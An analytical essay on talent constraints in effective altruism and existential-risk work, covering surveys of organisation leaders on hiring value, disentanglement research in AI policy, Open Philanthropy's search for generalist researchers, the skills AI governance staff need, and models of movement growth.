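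Generalist research fell among the skills leaders said they lacked between 2018 and 2024, but the change is hard to interpret. The movement may have trained enough generalists by 2024, or the change may reflect differences between the surveys. The later respondents used a different scale, came largely from organisations that serve the movement, and included people invited because they worked in communications or fundraising. Such a group might well rate media skills highly and research skills lower than research directors would. They also disagreed about most skills, though much less about leadership, policy expertise and operations.

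In 2018, leaders said that general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement most often decided whom they hired. 80,000 Hours was surprised at how little they mentioned specific skills, and their answer fits poorly with the idea that specific skills were the problem. A likely explanation is that applicants need a specific skill to be considered for a job, and leaders then choose between them on general ability.

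### What a recent hire was worth

Leaders consistently said that they lacked people more than money. In 2018 they rated their talent constraint at 2.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, and their funding constraint at 1.5. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked how much more good each organisation could do over three years if its funding doubled, and how much more if its pool of applicants doubled at the same quality. The average answers were 36% for funding and 48% for applicants, which also puts people ahead, but not by much.

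In 2016 organisations said how large a donation would have made up for not hiring their latest recruit. Their twelve answers averaged $505,000, with a median of $307,000. The question did not say whether the donation would come once or every year. 80,000 Hours later divided the average by four, the number of years that people in their late twenties typically stay in a job, and suggested that the true average might be as low as $126,000.

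The 2018 question was more precise. Leaders were asked how much money they would need today to be indifferent about a typical recent hire having to stop working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years. The median answer was $3 million for a senior hire, such as a director of research, and $450,000 for a junior one, such as a research assistant or an events organiser. The averages were higher, at $7.4 million and $1.05 million. Nine of the 27 people who answered for a senior hire said $10 million or more.

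80,000 Hours described these results as very similar to those of 2017, when a slightly different wording produced averages of $7.6 million and $1.2 million. The averages are similar, but the median for a senior hire had tripled from $1 million. Without one leader's answer, the 2017 average for a senior hire also falls to $3.6 million. Since there were about two dozen answers, that leader must have named roughly $100 million.

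The 2018 survey also covered jobs outside these organisations. Eighteen respondents said how much Open Philanthropy should pay for the community to gain someone who could get a particular job. The median was $2.5 million for a technical AI safety researcher, $1.43 million for an AI strategy researcher and $950,000 for a policy researcher at Johns Hopkins working on catastrophic biological risks. These figures are hard to use because respondents had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would come from that year's longtermist grants, and others from global health grants thirty years later.

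Leaders also seemed to be in a hurry. The median respondent would have traded a good hire now for two equally able people two years later, which implies that a hire must be about 41% more valuable for each year of delay to be worth as much. At that rate, someone who spends six years building skills elsewhere must come back eight times as useful. Ngo guessed that outside experience could make a person more than ten times as valuable, which would be just enough to justify the wait. But some leaders put little value on the second person because they had no use for two people with the same skills, which inflates the rate, and 80,000 Hours advised against making substantial career changes based on the answer.

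### Why they did not hire faster

The surveyed organisations had hired roughly 30 to 50 people over the previous year, and they sometimes turned away applicants who looked qualified. In October 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) tried to explain why they weren't hiring as fast as they could if a junior recruit was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

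Its main explanation was that leaders had valued people they already employed. The organisation had found, trained and learned to trust these people. It would still have to do all this for a future recruit, who may not work out and would take up senior staff's time in the meantime. An organisation can therefore be desperate to keep its last hire but see little point in looking for another.

Small organisations are also limited in how quickly they can grow, and most of the organisations surveyed had fewer than 30 staff. One that can absorb only three newcomers a year gains a lot if each of the three is slightly better, and it will still turn away the fourth-best applicant, who might be excellent. A bad hire can demoralise a team and undo the work of several good hires. 80,000 Hours had itself been given the standard advice for new companies, which is to hire slowly.

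80,000 Hours returned to the subject in May 2019 with a recap, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, which sets out what an accurate answer would include. The value of a hire is the extra impact the organisation has because of them, minus their salary, the value of what their manager could otherwise have done, and any other downsides, such as harm to the organisation's culture. If the organisation would otherwise have hired someone else, that person's value is also subtracted.

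Subtracting a fixed cost makes small differences between candidates look large. In the recap's example, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each would take up management time worth $100,000. That leaves $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the next but adds five times as much, and there is no reason to hire the third. An organisation like this would try hard to keep its best recruit while rejecting people almost as productive.

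The recap argues that even the figures in the millions are not absurd. GiveWell had about 25 employees and moved around $100 million a year to its recommended charities, so a recruit who improved those recommendations by 3% would in effect add $3 million a year. Subtracting $100,000 for salary and a generous $1 million for management time leaves $1.9 million a year, or $5.7 million over three years. But the 3% is hard to verify, and few of the other organisations directed close to $100 million.

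The figures may also be high because some organisations did not need more money. Suppose a well-funded institute could do so little with extra donations that each dollar was worth only ten cents to it. If losing a researcher meant losing $300,000 worth of useful work, the institute would need $3 million in compensation. That figure would mostly reflect how little the institute valued donations. It would be a good reason not to earn to give for that institute, but no reason against giving to a poorer one. Respondents could have considered passing the money on to other organisations, but 80,000 Hours expected that many had not.

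Some readers thought 80,000 Hours had explained away too much. In the discussion under *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, one reader who had recruited for another organisation short of talent argued that if hiring takes so much senior staff time, this is a reason to earn to give, because donors don't need training. Suppose a new hire would produce $1 million of value but use up senior time that could have produced $950,000 elsewhere. The net gain is $50,000, so an applicant who could have donated $200,000 should have done that instead.

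80,000 Hours agreed that an applicant should subtract the staff time used to hire them, but thought this deduction was modest. If hiring takes a month of a senior person's time, and that month is worth five months of a junior person's, the deduction is 5 months out of the 36 in a three-year period, or about 14%. It thought the respondents had probably already allowed for day-to-day management. The critic was not persuaded, and 80,000 Hours' own writing gives the critic some support. Its report on the 2018 survey says that it did not get respondents to consider what else their employees' time could achieve, and the recap says it would be very easy to forget the value of managers' time altogether. Most respondents answered within a couple of minutes.

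Another reader suggested that the word "talent" had covered two kinds of jobs. For senior jobs, such as running a research group, organisations really would take almost everyone who was good enough, because such people need little supervision or can supervise others. Junior jobs require less skill, but the number of hires is limited by how much attention experienced people can give them, since even someone who did nothing but train junior staff could not look after dozens. This fits the 2019 answers, in which the constraint leaders named most often, apart from money and talent, was the capacity to manage and train new staff. One leader said they could hire more researchers if they could supervise them better.

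Readers also worried about the effect on applicants. Doubling the number of applicants improves the best hire a little, but everyone else loses the time they spent applying, and some will lose interest in the movement. But 80,000 Hours had also seen people nearly not apply because they thought they had no chance, then get the job and do very well. One reader proposed that more people should consider each job but fewer should apply, which would require employers to be much clearer about what they want.

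### Three prices in 2024

The 2024 survey had separate questions for several things that earlier questions had combined. Leaders imagined a typical hiring round for a junior job and another for a senior one. For each, they said how much compensation they would need if they had to hire their second choice instead of their first, and how much if they had to leave the job unfilled. They then imagined a person with the same potential lifetime impact as one of their typical hires, and said how much money the whole movement would need to receive to make up for that person not joining.

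| Survey | What the money would make up for | Average, junior | Average, senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A recent hire being unable to work for anyone for three years | $1,050,000 | $7,400,000 |
| 2024 | Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024 | Leaving the job unfilled | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| 2024 | A comparable person not joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

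For someone with a job offer, the relevant figure is the amount in donations that would make up for hiring the second choice, since the employer would usually hire another applicant if they declined. For a junior recruit this is $88,737, or about $30,000 a year if they would stay for three years. If the applicant could earn enough elsewhere to donate more than this to the same organisation, its leaders would on average prefer the donations and the other candidate. Plenty of software engineers and doctors could give that much. For a senior recruit who would stay five years, the figure is about $91,000 a year, which far fewer people could give.

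This is only the employer's loss. It leaves out the work the rejected candidate would do elsewhere, which is why the field in the earlier example lost 7 units when its strongest candidate left, although she produced only 2 more than her successor. The price put on having to take the second choice is therefore too low for an applicant who cares about the whole field, unless the other candidate would do nothing useful elsewhere.

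The price leaders put on leaving a job empty helps an organisation decide whether to create the post, or a donor decide whether to fund it. It matters to an applicant only if nobody else suitable has applied. Rethink Priorities estimated what the second choice is worth compared with nobody by taking the price of an empty job and subtracting the price of hiring the second choice instead of the first. The averages were $189,667 for a junior job and $994,722 for a senior one. So leaders thought their second choice was still very valuable, which doesn't suggest a shortage of acceptable applicants for these jobs.

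However, the median for a junior second choice was only $95,000. Rethink Priorities notes that this is about what a hire costs once taxes and managers' time are included, so it may often not be worth hiring the second choice. But nobody knows how many leaders had already subtracted the salary they would save by leaving the job empty. For those who had, comparing their answer with the cost of a hire would subtract the salary twice.

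The amount leaders would pay for someone to join the movement can help community builders decide how much to spend on recruitment, but it doesn't help a person choose between two jobs within the movement, because that person has already joined.

None of these figures can be compared directly with those from 2018, so the drop from $7.4 million to $1.45 million for a senior hire does not show that demand collapsed. In 2018, leaders were asked to imagine a known employee being unable to work for any employer for three years, and Rethink Priorities says that the question made no adjustment for replacing them. In 2024, leaders were asked to imagine the job staying empty while whoever would have filled it could work elsewhere. The price of joining the movement comes closest to the old figures, though it covers a whole career rather than three years. If both averages for senior people were accurate,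 nearly all the value of a senior career would fall within three years. It seems more likely that leaders think of senior people as worth several million dollars and give similar answers to different questions.

### How far to trust the prices

In 2024, the highest answer to each money question was typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest. Some of this spread reflects real differences between organizations, since a grantmaker with billions to spend should put a different dollar value on a good recruit than a charity with four staff. An average of their answers is therefore accurate for neither, and an applicant would learn more by asking the employer.

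A few very high answers also pull the averages well above the medians, as the $100 million answer did in 2017. Rethink Priorities prefers averages because they better reflect the total value of many hires, which is right if the high answers are accurate. If a leader misread the question or exaggerated, the error distorts the average in proportion to its size. Rethink Priorities has also apparently raised one published figure, the junior price of the second choice, by three-quarters since a reader quoted it from the summary as $50,737.

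Two respondents to the 2024 survey wrote that they had felt rushed, and one said that many others had also found it very hard. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that confusion may partly explain the answers. Respondents were also confused in 2017, when many answered one of the trickier questions with the inverse of the number they meant, such as a half instead of two.

One reader checked whether the leaders' answers were consistent. Leaders valued a senior person joining the movement at about 16 times the difference between their first and second choices for a senior job. This implies a career of about 16 jobs, or 160 years if each job lasts ten years. The junior figures imply 23 jobs, or 40 with the earlier price. David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that the better comparison was with leaving a job empty, which gives a median ratio of about 5, a reasonable number of jobs for a career.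 The reader answered that, apart from a few senior roles, the usual alternative to a hire is a slightly weaker hire rather than an unfilled job.

Each of them is partly right. The gain from a newcomer is normally more than the gap between two candidates but less than the full value of the job. In the example, the gain was 7, the gap was 2 and the full value was 10. The leaders' estimates may be too high, but this test shows that only if displaced candidates do little of value, which is disputed.

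Moss pointed out that leaders had always put a very high value on hires, although surveys had put the question in several ways over the years. If their answers are misleading, he thought, it is more likely because they want to give respectable answers than because they misunderstand the question. A director who prices a colleague at $20,000 sounds ungrateful, and may also be admitting that the organisation does not achieve much. Asking more carefully would not remove this bias, and neither would asking more leaders if they all have the same reason to exaggerate.

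After 2018, 80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question in which a genie offers either to create an applicant who beats the next-best by as much as the last hire seemed to when hired, or to give a sum of money to whichever organisations the leader names. This would account for who would otherwise be hired, ignore what the employer learned only after hiring, and stop a rich organisation's indifference to donations from inflating the price. The 2024 survey also accounted for who would otherwise be hired, but still offered the money to the employer itself. Its respondents did have some use for money, as the median organisation said it could absorb another $5 million over a year before its extra spending became less than half as cost-effective.

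Other readers wanted to stop asking leaders for prices. One commenter on the forum version of *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* asked why anyone should keep using a question that had needed so much explanation. A commenter on the 2018 follow-up suggested asking leaders how hard they currently find it to fill their jobs, and how their pay compares with what their staff could earn elsewhere. These answers would be easier to check against the results of real searches, and might also show whether some organisations are underpaying, as Naik had suspected.

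## Generalist researchers, and the policy staff who depend on them

Generalist research is meant to work out what should be done about existential risks, so that policy staff can get governments to do it. With too few researchers, policy staff may have nothing useful to propose. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn argued that this had happened in AI policy. He had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, but the views were his own.

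### Making a vague question answerable

Flynn's essay includes an example from Ben Garfinkel, who had commented on a draft: how might advanced AI plausibly develop, and how would the best policies differ between these paths? AI might improve steadily, as machinery did during the Industrial Revolution, or it might jump from roughly the systems of 2017 to systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought something in between was more likely. Several well-known writers had each described a different path, but they struggled to explain their views even to each other, partly because the concepts were so vague.

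A generalist researcher's job is to decide which facts bear on a question and how they fit together. An economist could say how quickly earlier technologies spread, and a lawyer could say how courts would assign blame for an accident, but without that work both answers might be correct and still not help.

Strict liability, one of the policies Flynn considered unsettled, would make companies pay for any harm their AI caused, even if they had been careful. A generalist researcher might start by asking how this would prevent a catastrophe. Presumably small accidents would cost companies money, insurers would charge careless companies more, and everyone would become more careful before a large accident happened. But this works only if small accidents come first, which they probably would if AI improved steadily. If AI improved suddenly, the first serious accident might leave nobody to sue. By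 then, the rule might also have pushed development to countries with less careful companies.

The researcher's narrower question is now whether disasters with new technologies usually follow smaller failures of the same kind. A specialist in aviation or chemical accidents could study that without an opinion about AI.

The answer matters to policy staff, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose strict liability would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points if AI improves steadily, but raise it by 3 points if AI improves suddenly. The rule would then lower the overall risk only if the chance of steady improvement is above 60%. At 50% it would raise the risk by half a point, and at 80% it would lower the risk by one point. Someone excellent at drafting laws could spend years on this one without knowing whether it makes a catastrophe more likely.

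### Policy work on hold

Flynn called the researcher's part of this "disentanglement", which 80,000 Hours later listed among the skills that AI work lacked. He meant the term for fields whose concepts and methods are as unsettled as their questions. He considered nearly every concrete question in AI policy too tangled to act on. Nobody knew, for example, whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or loosen intellectual property law. He thought only three or four recommendations were safe to make, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races. Acting early on the rest could do lasting damage, since it is hard to pass the opposite of a law you have just lobbied for.

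He concluded that most people who wanted to work on AI policy, even extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly for the time being. He thought they should build their skills and get into influential positions, especially in the US government, so that they could act quickly once the direction was clear. Anyone who made progress on the tangled questions would be "creating jobs" for dozens or hundreds of others.

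This shortage is more severe than most of those described so far, because it leaves people in other roles idle. If Flynn was right, another policy specialist would have added almost nothing, just as another researcher adds almost nothing when every researcher needs their own engineer and none is available. But an engineer can help only so many researchers, while any number of policy staff can use the same answer, so a field can need disentanglement research badly and still need only a few people to do it.

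Those few are hard to find. Flynn had tried this research himself and thought he had failed. He compared the skill to an aptitude for mathematics or languages, which doesn't necessarily go with other talents. He could easily recognise good finished work, and gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom's as an example, but the only good way he knew to predict who would produce it was to look at who had done so before. His best advice to people who wanted to try was to read around, find a topic and "do magic".

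Some of Flynn's readers thought waiting was a mistake. One, who claimed an inside view of policymaking, pointed out that other people would write AI policy in the meantime, probably with less care. China had just published a national AI strategy, and a Washington think tank was hiring for an AI programme. This reader also thought early mistakes could be useful if they were reversible. For example, trying strict liability for two years might be more informative than further research, if the legislature could then repeal it. Flynn's case for waiting is strongest for decisions that are hard to undo, though the reader admitted that nobody may know in advance which those are.

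Another reader doubted that disentanglement was the right skill. This reader expected that ten smart effective altruists theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that someone with years of experience could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies that are just as complicated, so it may need people who have worked inside them more than people who are good with concepts. This seems right about how a ministry or company would respond to a new rule, but less convincing about whether AI will improve steadily or suddenly, since nobody has experience of that.

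### Whether policy still has to wait

Four years later, Luke Muehlhauser (2021) wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field. They still agreed on very little, including whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce existential risk. Agreement may even have declined over the previous few years, possibly because more people had joined the discussion. Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking for AI governance at Open Philanthropy, said this lack of clarity was one reason Open Philanthropy struggled to spend money as fast as it wanted to.

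He advised most people who wanted to work on these questions to first get experience in a key government or a leading AI company, and ideally in both, which is close to what Flynn's second critic had argued. He also thought agreement had been harder to reach in AI governance than in longtermist work on pandemics, so Flynn's argument may not apply to existential risk in general.

By late 2022 AI governance had plenty of proposals, but it was hard to tell which would help. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people what they thought of funding 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. Its organisers ran it because they, too, believed that a lack of strategic clarity was holding the field back.

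Several people who run AI safety programmes now say that the field has more good ideas than people to carry them out. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) rejects the claim that there are too few good ideas to employ many more people, and lists eight research areas where they could work. AI governance is one of the eight, but most of the others are technical, so little of the list concerns policy.

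Policies that have stalled despite broad agreement are better evidence. One example is a rule requiring sellers of custom-made DNA to screen their orders. Biosecurity specialists have recommended it for years and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but by mid-2026 screening was still not mandatory. More research on whether screening is a good idea would probably not help much. The rule needs people who can draft it, negotiate over it and persuade officials to act.

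The research most like disentanglement has meanwhile moved further from everyday policy. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* (2026) calls it macrostrategy and gives examples such as how to divide resources in space and how to govern digital beings. These questions are usually several steps away from anything a policymaker could act on right away. The research has had some influence. Toby Ord, for example, advised the office of the UN Secretary-General after writing a book on existential risk at FHI, and contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation. But this shows only that officials can take up such ideas, and they may not have been waiting for them.

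So Flynn's claim no longer seems true of AI policy as a whole, and he has since marked the essay "No longer endorsed". Policy staff have plenty of work that doesn't depend on answering the deepest questions. The claim is still plausible for decisions that would be hard to reverse and that experts disagree about, such as whether governments should try to slow AI down. A long list of ideas doesn't help much with such decisions if some of the ideas would make things worse.

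A student who wants to do this research also has to find someone to pay for it. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people work full-time on the questions that concern AI. It sees this as a reason to join them, since so much remains to be done, but it also warns that there are few employers, and that these are very selective and have very small teams. FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, which used to employ such researchers, have both closed.

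### Open Philanthropy's search for generalists

One of Flynn's readers suggested that, if good work is so easy to recognise, someone could find people with this rare skill by setting a vague question, asking for an essay of one or two pages, and grading the results. Most essays would fail within a paragraph or two. Open Philanthropy tried something similar five months later, when it began its 2018 search for generalist research analysts. Karnofsky, in *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy* (2018), expected most new analysts to try both comparing causes and investigating grants, and then to do more of whichever suited them.

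Employers want several skills for such work. 80,000 Hours lists good research taste, defined as noticing which questions matter, and the ability to reach reasonable conclusions about messy questions and notice when you are unsure. Muehlhauser advised future applicants to practise explaining complicated subjects clearly and making Fermi estimates, rough calculations that break an unknown quantity into parts you can guess. He also recommended training in calibration, or being right about as often as you expect to be.

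Calibration is fairly easy to test. If someone gives fifty answers and says they are 80% sure of each, about forty should be right. There is no similar test for decisions about which questions matter. An analyst who tells a foundation to spend more on preventing pandemics and less on preventing nuclear war may not find out for decades whether this was good advice, and even then the absence of a pandemic would prove little.

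Open Philanthropy used a résumé screen, three work tests that applicants did at home, an interview and the three-month trial. Some of the tests came from GiveWell, which had refined them over several years. Muehlhauser thought these were fairer and more reliable than the others, but they had less to do with the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was closer to the job but harder to interpret. Employers filling unusual jobs will often face this trade-off, because it takes years to refine a test and by then the job may have changed.

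The trial did not fully solve the problem either. Nearly everyone on it assessed the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare grants and also did projects chosen to suit them. They found it more stressful than the organisers had expected, and it was unclear how Open Philanthropy planned to judge their work. Although it had found a large pool of strong applicants, Open Philanthropy planned afterwards to try out far fewer people each year and to tailor each trial to the person.

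Muehlhauser also reports how the strongest applicants came to apply.

| Group | Number of people | Heard of the job from several sources in existing networks | Might not have applied without encouragement from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performers on the work tests | 58 | 90% | 26% |
| Invited to the trial | 17 | At least 10 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | At least 2 | 3 |

None of the 58 came from the organisation's approaches to strangers. About a quarter of them might not have applied without encouragement, but so might three of the five who were hired. These figures include anyone Muehlhauser thought had at least a 25% chance of not applying without it. Perhaps many of the best candidates underrate themselves. Staff may also have encouraged people they already thought were good, or judged people they knew more favourably, although they graded some of the tests without seeing names.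 With only five hires, the difference could easily be due to chance.

An employer with quite good tests can still reject many people who would have done well. In an invented example, 10 of 100 strong applicants would excel at a job, and a test passes 80% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90. Then 26 people pass, only 8 of whom would excel, and 2 people who would have excelled are rejected. Errors like these are why an employer may need a long trial after the test, and why the people it rejects can't infer much about their ability.

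When a job has many applicants and few hires, the employer could lack money for salaries, lack suitable applicants, or be unable to identify or use the suitable ones. Open Philanthropy was not short of money. Its demanding process did not drive many people away either, since fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew. Visas may have been part of the problem, because 30% of the 58 best performers needed one to work in the United States, and these were fairly hard to get.

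Muehlhauser gave most weight to the third explanation. Open Philanthropy would have to define its work better and write training materials, which he thought could take years, before it could employ most of even its strongest applicants. The organisation seems to have had the same problem Flynn described for a whole field, and more applicants would not have fixed it, because someone had to disentangle the work before other people could do it.

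### The case for specialists

In the 2016 survey by 80,000 Hours, ten of the sixteen organisations were looking for generalist researchers, more than for any other role. But when asked which talent the whole community needed more of, several respondents said specialist researchers were scarcer. Three comments mentioned a need for economists, and three mentioned a need for scientists, especially biologists. Some respondents wanted AI researchers or policy experts, and one said that policy had "seemed like the biggest gap to me in the last year".

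As with the later votes on policy experts, a respondent could want another generalist for their own office and still think the community had too few biologists. 80,000 Hours published only twelve comments, all anonymous.

Some respondents saw the issue as experience, not specialisation. One wanted "competent (experienced!) generalists, as opposed to competent, young up-and-comers", and another asked for experienced people in general. Young specialists would not meet either request. Another respondent wanted specialists with deep experience in fields such as biosecurity who could also do some of a generalist's work by connecting the community with those fields, both intellectually and socially.

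Flynn wanted specialists too, although he put disentanglement first. He asked for people who knew Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting, economics or law, because he expected their knowledge to help answer the strategic questions. In the liability example, the generalist researcher could only have guessed about accidents without help from somebody who had studied them. The two kinds of researcher complement each other, so which one a project needs more depends on how many of each it already has. A community with many philosophers and few biologists, as this one seemed to be in 2016, would probably gain more from another biologist.

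### What policy staff need to know

The latest information on policy jobs comes mostly from the AI field. In late 2025, MATS, which runs a research fellowship in AI safety, asked hiring managers and others what candidates lacked. For governance jobs, they said the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what regulators can do, or how governments make policy. This rests on a small sample, since MATS spoke to fewer people about governance than about technical research.

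Suppose a researcher wants AI companies to tell the US government when a system fails a safety test. She may know exactly which tests matter, but she can't learn from research on them whether an agency can already demand the results or whether Congress must pass a law. If it needs a law, she also has to know which committee would handle the bill, which members might support it, and whether it is worth trying before the next election. She might then have to accept a version that covers half the tests.

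According to MATS, much of this knowledge is tacit, so reading alone does not teach it. Among equally analytical candidates, those who succeed are better than those who struggle at working with people who disagree with them, accepting partial wins and persisting through frustrating procedures. Most of the work is explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings and short memos. The interviewees recommended placing candidates in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which they thought far more valuable than independent policy projects.

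*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, gives a similar list of skills, but it relies heavily on MATS and so is not independent confirmation. It also lists obstacles unrelated to ability. Work on American policy usually requires living in or near Washington, and European work usually means Brussels. Some government jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. Few people who understand AI safety well will meet all these conditions.

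The review counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and gives a rough estimate of several hundred graduates a year. At least a few of these fellowships left places unfilled despite receiving plenty of applications. The review suggests that too few applicants may have met the basic requirements, which would make policy work another area where few of the many applicants are acceptable. As with Open Philanthropy's search, the selection process may also have missed good people.

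According to the review, other unpublished data point to a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Readers cannot check these data, and the review says there is almost no public information about what policy organisations need. The most comprehensive public account it found was a 2023 post by Sam Clarke, who suggested that think tanks, nonprofits and AI companies all needed researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda. If he was right, people who could decide what to study were still in demand six years after Flynn's essay.

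People also disagree about how much hands-on experience teaches. Critics complained that the people who fund AI policy work had rarely done advocacy themselves. A grantmaker told the review's author that such experience is less valuable than it seems, because policy results come slowly and are hard to trace to any one action, so even advocates often disagree about which of their efforts helped. The grantmaker had entered the profession early, and so had a personal reason to think this.

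The interviewees and the grantmaker may be talking about different things. A year in a congressional office can teach someone how a bill becomes law, because she will see bills succeed and fail. It is much less likely to teach her whether a particular law would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. She would still need to rely on someone else's research for that, or do her own.

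## Community builders and the argument from multiplication

Community builders, unlike researchers and policy staff, contribute mainly through other people's work. If a builder persuades two people as able as herself to work on preventing engineered pandemics, and neither would otherwise have done so, the field gains twice as much as if she had taken up the work herself. This multiplier argument doesn't require her to be an outstanding researcher or administrator, as long as she can find people at least as good as she would have been.

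Wage (2012) made an early version of this argument in *The haste consideration*, published by 80,000 Hours. He argued that resources for improving the world are worth far more if they arrive sooner. He thought winning over one equally committed person in two years could do more good than a lifetime of working alone, because the recruit's career roughly replaces the one the recruiter had planned, and the recruiter still has the rest of her own. He concluded that people should choose careers more for what they can do in the next few years than for what they might do later, which is close to the opposite of Ngo's advice to spend those years building skills.

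### How long recruits take to catch up

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on time. A builder only recruits, and every two years she finds one person as able as herself. Each recruit starts work immediately and stays. After four years the recruits have supplied 2 person-years of work, against the 4 she would have supplied by doing the work herself. The totals are equal at six years, and after ten years the recruits have supplied 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 person-years, against her 10.

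But some of these recruits would have come anyway, and others will leave. If only a quarter of the gain is real, the two are level at 18 years. In general, if a builder finds a recruit every s years and a share f of the gain is real, they are level after

s × (1 + 2/f) years.

| Time to find one recruit | All of the gain is real | Half is real | A quarter is real | A tenth is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
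| 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 9 years | 21 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 10 years | 18 years | 42 years |
| 4 years | 12 years | 20 years | 36 years | 84 years |

If each recruit in the original example needed two years of training before becoming useful, the break-even point would move from six years to about nine.

If 5% of the recruits left each year, the ten-year total would fall from 20 person-years to about 17, and at 20% a year it would still be about 11. Recruits who would have come anyway weaken the argument more than recruits who leave, because they add nothing even in their first year.

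A community builder who expects the most important decisions about a risk to come within five years should probably work on it directly, unless she recruits unusually fast. If she expects thirty years of work, the case for recruiting is much stronger, even if many of the people she brings in would have joined without her.

### What models of growth recommend

The simple example leaves out the people whom the recruits will recruit. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, includes them by looking at the growth of a whole movement. He describes people by their awareness, meaning how much they know about the movement, and their inclination, meaning how much they like it or would like it if they knew more. People with plenty of both join. Growth eventually stops because the useful work is done, nearly everyone agrees, many of the people who know about the movement don't support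 it, or support collapses.

If the movement's eventual size is fixed, recruiting can only make it reach that size sooner. Then

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time by which growth comes forward.

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra members bring its growth forward by a day, which is worth 90,000 days of work, or about 250 years. Each of the ten is therefore worth about 25 years of direct work. The figure drops to about 2.5 years if the eventual size is 20,000 and rises to about 2,500 years if it is 10 million.

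A young movement has most of its growth ahead of it, so Cotton-Barratt thinks the effect on growth should weigh heavily in its choices. Once a movement is near its full size, there is little growth left to bring forward, so direct work is usually better.

The calculation assumes that members cause most of the growth. If people join mostly because of outside events, such as a pandemic that makes them worry about pathogens, an extra member today may bring forward very little growth. The calculation also assumes that all members are equally useful and that work is equally valuable whenever it happens. Counting new members probably overstates the gain too. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of persuading ten people who already consider themselves almost members to fill in a form, which adds ten members but doesn't replenish the group of people who are nearly ready to join.

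Recruiting can also shrink a movement in the long run. Suppose a movement of 10,000 is heading for a million, and a controversial stunt would bring in 300 people, a month's growth, but put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. If the damage lasts, the movement ends up 10,000 people smaller, though the stunt looks worthwhile when judged against the present membership, 1% of which is only 100 people. Twenty years after growth stops, the stunt has prevented more than twice as much work as it added. Cotton-Barratt therefore thought that effective altruism should generally care more about being liked than about being widely known.

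He treated existential risk differently from global poverty. Charities had already shown that they could help poor people, but there was little credible work on existential risk to show a potential recruit. In 2015 he thought doing such work, and setting out what else needed doing, was one of the best ways to attract people to the field.

Cotton-Barratt also estimated that getting one person into effective altruism was worth about $300,000. He guessed that the movement might eventually do $10 billion worth of direct work a year, and that a recruit would bring this forward by 0.025 days. That gives about $700,000, which he reduced to $300,000 because later work may be worth less and recruits might have done something useful anyway. He said his numbers were "basically pulled out of my head". Before that reduction, the same calculation gives about $17,000 with his low guess for the movement's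 eventual size and $3.4 million with his high one, so the estimate depends mostly on his guess about how large the movement will get.

The movement's growth did slow. Nine years after Wage's article, *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* estimated that the movement grew by over 50% a year around 2010 but only about 10% a year from 2018 to 2020. A movement growing by 50% a year doubles in less than two years, which is roughly what Wage had in mind, but at 10% a year doubling takes more than seven.

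*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021), by Nuño Sempere and Philip Trammell, adds money to the problem. Their movement can put people and money into direct work or recruiting, and can invest whatever money it doesn't spend. Some members leave or die each year, and recruiting gets steadily harder. They consider a "patient" movement, for which

δ < r − γη.

Here δ is the yearly rate at which the movement discounts the future, including the risk that it loses its money or that a catastrophe ends everything. The return on its investments is r, worker productivity grows at rate γ, and η measures how quickly additional direct work loses value. If investments return 6%, productivity grows by 2% and η is 1, a movement is patient if it discounts the future by less than 4% a year.

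Sempere and Trammell find that a patient movement should eventually settle at a constant size, with a fixed share of its members recruiting and a fixed share doing direct work. For example, a movement might lose 5% of its members a year and recruit five times the square root of its size. With 2,500 members, it would gain 250 a year and lose 125. With 10,000, it would gain and lose 500, so it would stop growing. The result depends on recruiting becoming so hard that extra money no longer helps much. If money could always buy more recruits, the movement could grow forever, and Sempere and Trammell accept that evidence from past movements might show this.

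Their conclusion about money is more extreme. Spending on recruiting and spending on direct work both grow, but almost always at different rates, so nearly all spending eventually goes to one of them. If money makes up for a shortage of workers best when it is spent on recruiting, nearly all of it goes there, which they call a "Ponzi-esque" state. The name is slightly unfair, because a fixed share of members would still do direct work. They also conclude that a patient movement should eventually phase out earning to give as its wealth grows, although some members may be much better at earning than at anything else.

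An unfinished earlier draft by Sempere (2021), *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, reached a different conclusion about people. There, nearly all of the labour, as well as the money, eventually goes either to recruiting or to direct work. According to the draft, if recruiting returns 10% a year in a movement's early years and investments return 6%, the movement should recruit until the return on recruiting falls to about 6%. A poor movement that can't borrow enough to do this at once should put nearly all its money into recruiting and grow quickly.

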